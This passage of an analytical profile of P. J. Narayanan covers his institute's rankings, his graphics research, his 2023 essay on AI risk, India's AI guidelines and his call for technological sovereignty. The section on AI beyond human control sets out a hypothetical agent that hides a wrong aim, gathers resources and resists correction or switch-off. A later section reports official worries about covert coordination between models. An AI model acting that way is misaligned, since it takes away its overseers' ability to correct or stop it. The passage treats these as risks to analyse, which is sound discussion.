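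Most of the evidence comes from the project itself. Nagpur Today's *Aapli Buses equipped with ADAS technology see significant drop in mishaps* (2024) takes the 41 per cent figure from a report that iRASTE gave the city. *Revolutionizing Road Safety using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was presented at a conference by Velmurugan and Thakur, one from the road laboratory and one from INAI, both project partners. A follow-up on three highways in Telangana produced a similar claim of 40 per cent fewer accidents, which ThePrint described as an initial finding. ACM India, which Narayanan once led, gave iRASTE an honourable mention for applied innovation in February 2026.

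### The AI ranking

Narayanan said in his handover statement that the institute ranked first in India and in the world's top 100 for AI research. He did not name the ranking, but the institute had earlier made a similar claim about AI and robotics from 2008 to 2018, based on CSRankings, a website that scores computer science departments by their publications.

According to its *FAQ*, CSRankings counts papers of at least six pages at a short list of leading conferences. It splits the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor who writes with three students earns a quarter of a point. It ignores citations and reputation. To combine n fields, it adds one to a department's score in each field, multiplies the results and takes the nth root.

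This formula rewards breadth. The site's AI group covers five fields: general AI, vision, machine learning, language, and web search. A hypothetical department with 30 points in vision and none elsewhere would score the fifth root of 31, or about 2. One with 3 points in every field would score 4, with half as many points in total. IIIT Hyderabad had built groups in language, vision and data science since its early years, so it could lead India in the combined list without leading in every field. Its own AI group was also large, which helps because the site does not adjust for a department's size.

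Three months after Narayanan stepped down, IIIT Hyderabad (2025) reported its rankings by field. It ranked first in India and 94th in the world in computer vision, first in India and 37th in the world in robotics, and fourth in India in "core Artificial Intelligence". His claim may therefore hold for a particular group of fields and span of years, but it is too broad as an unqualified statement about AI research.

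Rankings based on other measures give quite different results. In the 2026 QS ranking for computer science, which relies partly on surveys of academics and employers, IIIT Hyderabad was in the 551–600 band, while NDTV reported that six other Indian institutions were in the top 100. In NIRF's engineering list, it fell from 38th in 2018 to 62nd in 2022, then returned to 38th in 2025. Shukla objects that NIRF favours large colleges with guaranteed government money, because some of its measures, such as total research funding, are not adjusted for size. The objection is reasonable, though the institute's place in CSRankings also depends on totals.

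### Research as director

Narayanan continued to publish while he ran the institute. In 2016 the Indian National Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow. The academy's *Expert Profile View* lists Virtualized Reality, GPU computing and the 3D capture of everyday scenes as his main contributions.

In 2022 he shared a best-paper award at the ACM SIGGRAPH Symposium on Interactive 3D Graphics and Games, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *Narayanan P J*. He wrote the paper, *Bringing Linearly Transformed Cosines to Anisotropic GGX*, with Aakash KT, Eric Heitz and Jonathan Dupuy. It is about drawing a lamp's reflection in a rough surface fast enough for a video game.

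To colour one point on the surface, a program must add up the light arriving from every part of the lamp, weighted by how strongly the surface reflects it towards the viewer. GGX is a standard formula for those weights. The weighted sum has no simple exact formula for a lamp with straight edges, and sampling hundreds of directions per pixel is too slow.

Linearly transformed cosines get round this by replacing GGX with a similar shape that is easy to sum. The starting point is a cosine lobe, D₀, a set of weights that is greatest straight above the surface and falls to zero at the horizon. Multiplying every direction by a 3 by 3 matrix M stretches and tilts the lobe into a new one, D, that closely resembles a GGX highlight. If P is the lamp's outline as seen from the surface, then

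∫ D over P = ∫ D₀ over M⁻¹P

The program can therefore keep the simple lobe unchanged and transform the lamp. It multiplies the lamp's corners by the inverse of M, then applies a known formula with one term for each edge.

It looks up M in a precomputed table. For a surface that is equally rough in every direction, the table needs two dimensions, roughness and viewing angle. Brushed metal is anisotropic because its fine parallel grooves make it rougher across the grain than along it, so its table needs four dimensions, two for roughness and two for viewing angle. With 64 steps in each dimension, the table would grow from 4,096 entries to nearly 17 million. Narayanan and his co-authors kept it at 4,096 by using eight steps in each dimension.

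Such a coarse table works only if the program can blend neighbouring entries, which was one of the harder parts. The cosine lobe is round, so rotating it half a turn before applying M changes nothing. M therefore produces exactly the same highlight as a copy of M with its first two columns negated. But if the program averages the two matrices, those columns cancel to zero and the highlight collapses. Narayanan and his co-authors used symmetries of this kind to choose matrices that blend smoothly.

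### Handover

Narayanan announced at the convocation on 12 July 2025 that he would step down as director but stay on the faculty. On 20 August 2025 he handed over to Shukla, a cybersecurity researcher from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kanpur. Shukla said one of his priorities would be a cybersecurity research centre.

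## Public statements on AI and technological independence, and his present role

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Narayanan published an essay called *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?* on IIIT Hyderabad's blog. The Hindu ran a shorter version as an opinion article. He was then director of the institute and a member of the Technology Policy Council of ACM, whose Indian arm he had once led. The council had issued principles for responsible algorithmic systems in October 2022, mainly to help developers avoid unintended bias. Narayanan cited them but said the essay's views were his own.

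He was responding to a series of public warnings about AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety then issued a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind.

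### Narrow tools and general intelligence

Narayanan began by distinguishing narrow from general ability. He said AI systems had outperformed people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and were more useful the narrower the task. They did worse on broad or badly defined tasks because they lacked common sense. He gave the example of a robot that correctly transcribes an announcement of a fire in the building but stays where it is.

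Narayanan defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as intelligence that is not limited or narrow. He saw no credible effort to build it, and thought nobody knew how to begin. Some researchers had seen "sparks" of it in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. He sided with those who disagreed, because language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. He called them "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for programs that produce likely words without grasping their meaning, and pointed out that they invented Nobel prizes and academic references. He thought neither the current models nor their successors were close to AGI, but reserved judgement on whether it would ever arrive. He dismissed as baseless the claim that language models would lead directly to human extinction, and put the odds that their successors would soon take over the world at zero or close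 to it.

This combines a forecast of what language models would be able to do with a judgement about whether they could wipe out humanity. The judgement could be right even if the forecast is wrong, because people might keep control of very capable machines.

The forecast now looks wrong. By late 2026 language models work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Computer checkers have verified every step of some of those proofs, so fluent guessing can't explain them. Current models can also work out how to respond to a fire alarm. "Not even close" no longer describes these models, though they still make odd mistakes, and whether they amount to AGI depends on the definition.

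The argument from word prediction was weak even in 2023. A program that must predict what follows "37 × 48 =" could have memorised the answer, 1,776, because there are only 8,100 products of two-digit numbers. But there are about 80 billion billion products of ten-digit numbers, and no collection of text contains them all. A program that predicted those reliably would have to do something equivalent to multiplication. We can therefore infer little about what a model must learn from the fact that its task is to predict words. Since 2023, developers have also trained models by rewarding correct solutions to problems, so prediction is now only part of the training.

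Two and a half years later, B. Ravindran, who heads data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, made a forecast similar to Narayanan's. In an interview with Warrier (2025), *TCS Hiring 2 Bus Loads Of Kids Every Year Won't Happen*, he expected the hype about superintelligence to fade because the leading models would not live up to it, although AI for coding and search was already delivering results.

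### AI beyond human control

Narayanan also described three possible dangers in the essay: superhuman AI that escapes human control, malicious people with powerful AI, and capable systems whose workings nobody understands. He wrote that he did not worry at all about the first, which he pictured as a machine enslaving people. The only reason he gave was that language models were nowhere near general intelligence. That reason has weakened, so his judgement now needs another argument to support it.

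There is reason to worry about AI even if it has no desire to dominate. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to raise profits and gives it access to the company's email, bank accounts and software. The agent's aims came from training, in which developers rewarded behaviour that scored well, and different aims can produce the same behaviour in every test. An agent that follows its instructions will act the same as one that raises the profit figure by any means, until breaking an instruction would raise the figure.

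Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no interruptions. An agent with the wrong aim would therefore be more likely to achieve it if it hid that the aim was wrong and kept people from correcting it or switching it off. If it were better than its supervisors at planning and hacking, they might find out too late. Competition makes this worse, because a company that gives its agents less access may lose business to one that gives them more.

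Narayanan accepted one premise of this argument elsewhere in the essay. He warned that machine-learning systems are inscrutable and can pick up behaviour their creators never intended. He was thinking of unfairness to particular groups, but the same process could give a system the wrong aims.

He could reply that every step has to hold and that several might not. Language models learn from human writing, so they may understand what people mean by an instruction better than older theories of AI assumed. Developers can limit an agent's access and use other AI systems to watch it. Losing control of an agent is also far short of extinction, because a rogue system would need people to run power stations and chip factories and to make repairs, at least until robots can replace them. So far, companies can also turn their models off. When the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict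 two of its models in June 2026, the company withdrew them from all its customers at once.

These are good reasons to think extinction unlikely. The switch-off is the weakest, because the worry is about a system that would resist being switched off, and nothing suggests that these models did. The reasons also don't rule extinction out, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths. Narayanan was right that no takeover was imminent in 2023, but "baseless" was too strong, and it is harder to defend now that the systems are much more capable.

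### Malicious people and inscrutable systems

Narayanan took malicious use much more seriously. He compared AI tools to guns that can fire at many places with a single trigger, and listed fake news, manipulated elections, psychological harm and "smart" weapons as examples. He thought governments might approve of such attacks on their enemies. He saw no easy defence and thought bans would not work.

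His pessimism is more justified for small tools than for the most powerful ones. He wrote that AI tools are fairly easy to build, but also that most recent advances had come from a few companies with enormous computing resources. Governments can regulate so few companies. The June 2026 order is an example. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards of one of its models. Such an order works because the model runs on computers the company controls. It would not work on a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

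He most wanted people to discuss the danger of unintentional harm from systems that nobody can inspect. He noted that face recognition had proved more accurate for fair-skinned men than for dark-skinned women, and that similar errors in a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis could be catastrophic. He also worried that cameras using AI could track everyone all the time.

An overall error rate can hide such errors. If 90 per cent of the faces in a test belong to one group, and the program gets 1 per cent of those wrong and 30 per cent of the others, its overall error rate is only 3.9 per cent. Testers can see the problem only by measuring each group separately, and a test set from another country may not include the right groups at all. Narayanan therefore wanted systematic evaluation in India, where most of the AI systems in use came from the West.

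Later experience in India supports him on this point. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) gives the example of *hari ba*, the Ho people's name for the edible flowers of the amaltas tree. An AI model asked for a recipe took the name for a misspelling of a different vegetable dish. Manabendra Saharia of IIT Delhi told the magazine that global models for analysing satellite and map data perform poorly in India because the country is so varied and good training data is scarce. Narayanan thought such problems were solvable, and some have been partly solved. BharatGen, a government-funded project to build Indian AI models, trained a system that assesses spoken English on dialects from Maharashtra so that it would not mark students down for their accents.

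### Drug trials, pauses and India's rules

Narayanan argued for regulation mainly by comparing AI with medicine. A drug goes through years of trials before doctors can prescribe it, but a company can release an AI system to millions of people at once with no public oversight. The comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers. It is less helpful for deciding how to test AI, because a drug has a fixed composition and treats particular conditions, while developers keep changing a general AI model and people use it for thousands of purposes. Testing each important use separately, such as reading X-rays or screening job applicants, is more practical.

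He rejected bans and pauses on AI research as impractical and ineffective, and feared they would distract from harms he considered more serious. This is consistent with wanting something like drug trials for AI, since trials delay a product's sale without restricting research. But under that standard, developers would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, which includes addressing the worst outcome, loss of control, even if critics haven't proved it likely.

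The United States has since moved slightly towards checks before release. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that President Trump had signed an order requiring federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month. The vetting covers national security, a much narrower concern than the fairness and safety Narayanan had in mind.

He wanted India to have a framework like the European Union's AI Act, then close to adoption, which sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans a few uses and sets binding duties for high-risk ones. He added that Indian regulation had been both heavy-handed and lax in the past.

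On 5 November 2025, India published its own framework, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A committee appointed by the electronics and IT ministry wrote it around seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". The committee preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance, and saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. In December, a minister told parliament that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI. But according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), they create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

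| What Narayanan asked for in 2023 | India's position by February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systematic evaluation of AI in Indian conditions | An AI Safety Institute, and plans for Indian test data |
| Checks before large-scale deployment | No new statutory audits; existing regulators may act |
| A framework based on levels of risk | A recommendation that liability depend partly on risk; no Indian risk classification yet |
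| Public oversight of AI companies | Existing laws and mostly voluntary commitments |

The result uses his vocabulary but has much less force than the European law he pointed to. Any risk-based system depends on a classification of risks, which Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still listed as something to develop. India did adopt binding rules in 2026 on deepfakes and other AI-generated content, with shorter deadlines for taking it down. Government contracts may also serve some of the purposes of a law. Deccan Chronicle's *IIIT-H Study On AI Procurement Wins Best Paper Award At IPPN Conference* (2026) reported that researchers at IIIT Hyderabad had found public purchasing and outsourcing were becoming important in shaping how India governs AI.

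The committee also addressed the danger that Narayanan had dismissed. It warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols and cause "disruptive loss of control", and it recommended monitoring, audit trails and human involvement in critical decisions. This is a milder concern than extinction. The same document discusses bias, discrimination and deepfakes at length, so attention to loss of control did not keep the committee from addressing the harms he cared about.

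### The Independence Day address

On India's Independence Day, 15 August 2025, Narayanan gave an address to the institute titled *Independence in the Age of Algorithms*. He argued that political independence is incomplete without technological sovereignty, a country's ability to run and maintain its essential software and hardware without depending on foreign companies. Banks, power systems and trains in India run on systems that a few companies control, nearly all from one country. He asked how India would cope if those companies turned off their cloud or AI services, out of malice or on a government's order.

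He said that this had recently happened to one company "under the guise of sanctions". He did not name it, but he almost certainly meant Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, which had about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara's refinery on 18 July 2025. Ten days later Nayara announced that Microsoft had cut off its services, and blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to S&P Global. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored its email, Teams and other services on 30 July, before the hearing, as Rediff (2025) reported.

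The case supports Narayanan's point, since an American supplier applied European sanctions to an Indian company operating in India. But "guise" is unfair, because the sanctions were real and named the refinery. The quick restoration suggests that Indian customers have some leverage, though a refiner with 8 per cent of national capacity has more than a small firm would.

His warning about AI services came true ten months later. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the same day to make sure it complied. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The order showed that one government could cut off the rest of the world from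 a widely used AI service overnight, although it did not single out India and American customers also lost access. Indian developers and policy analysts responded by calling for independent AI infrastructure.

### Could 50 people build an operating system?

Narayanan's remedy started with basic software. He said India had no operating system, database or compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) that Indians controlled or maintained. He proposed making safe versions from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. He estimated that 50 professionals could produce an operating system in a few months, with all its code known and verified.

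Taken literally, the claim about operating systems is wrong. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government body, has published BOSS Linux since 2007. In 2023 the defence ministry decided to replace Windows with Maya, also Linux-based, on its internet-connected computers, and a company incubated at IIT Madras introduced BharOS for phones. A narrower claim is easier to defend, because all three adapt larger projects (Debian, Ubuntu and Android) whose developers are mostly outside India, and none has displaced Windows or ordinary Android among the public.

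The estimate of 50 people depends on what "verified" means. Fifty people working for six months amount to 25 person-years, which is plenty to assemble a Linux system and remove what it doesn't need. Reading all the code would be much harder. The Linux kernel, the core of the system, has about 40 million lines, so each person would have to check some 6,400 lines every working day. Most of those lines are for hardware that any one computer lacks. If the team kept a tenth of them, each person would have a manageable 640 lines a day, but the team would still have to check the web browser, the desktop and thousands of other components.

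Mathematical proof, the strictest kind of verification, takes far longer. In 2009, Australian researchers finished proving that seL4, a small kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI may now greatly reduce that labour, but the best systems for the job belong to the kind of foreign company that Narayanan wants India to rely on less.

He was right to include a compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a tampered compiler can insert a back door into the programs it translates and leave no trace in their source code. A team could read every line of an operating system's source code and still produce an unsafe system if it used such a compiler.

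Narayanan considered maintenance the hard part. He thought the project would be viable if enough users would accept a system "a little behind" the others. A delay in adding features is only inconvenient, but late security fixes are dangerous because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The team would have to check and apply urgent fixes within days, for as long as anyone used the system. A government department can order its staff to use such a system, which may be why defence was an early customer.

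More importantly, an Indian operating system would not have helped in either cut-off. Nayara lost email and other services that ran on Microsoft's computers, and Anthropic's customers lost models that ran in data centres. Narayanan conceded the general point in the same address, saying that "the real control is now through the cloud and data", even where the software is open. Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, and Android are both open source, but they have not made the countries that use them independent. A verified operating system would protect against hidden back doors, but to survive a cut-off, India would need data centres, email services and AI models under its own control.

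India has begun work on some of these. By February 2026 the government's AI programme offered researchers and start-ups subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs. That month BharatGen, whose members include IIIT Hyderabad, presented a language model for 22 Indian languages with 17 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), according to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026). The largest openly available models have about a trillion parameters. An Indian model on Indian computers can't be switched off from abroad, but GPUs come from foreign suppliers, so some of the dependence shifts from foreign services to foreign chips.

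Narayanan said that the means existed and only the will was lacking. His successor as director, Sandeep Shukla, emphasized funding more. Before the 2026 budget, Shukla said that India could not build semiconductors or secure operating systems without strong investment in higher education and research, according to IIIT Hyderabad. Narayanan's own complaints about research funding support Shukla's view, and years of maintenance would also require money for salaries.

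### Since August 2025

Narayanan handed over the directorship five days after the address and is now a professor at IIIT Hyderabad. Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi, lists him as an adviser to its School of Advanced Computing. His title in its profile is still director of IIIT Hyderabad, so the profile is at least partly out of date.

On 29 January 2026 he attended Prime Minister Narendra Modi's meeting on AI with company heads and academics. Modi urged the use of Indian technology in key sectors, but the official account, PMIndia's *PM interacts with CEOs and Experts working in AI Sector*, records nothing Narayanan said. He appears in IIIT Hyderabad's news headlines only once between the handover and October 2026, for this meeting, and his last post on the institute's blog is the Independence Day address. His known views on technological independence therefore date from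 August 2025, before the order against Anthropic. Those on AGI and extinction date from June 2023, and he may have changed his mind since.
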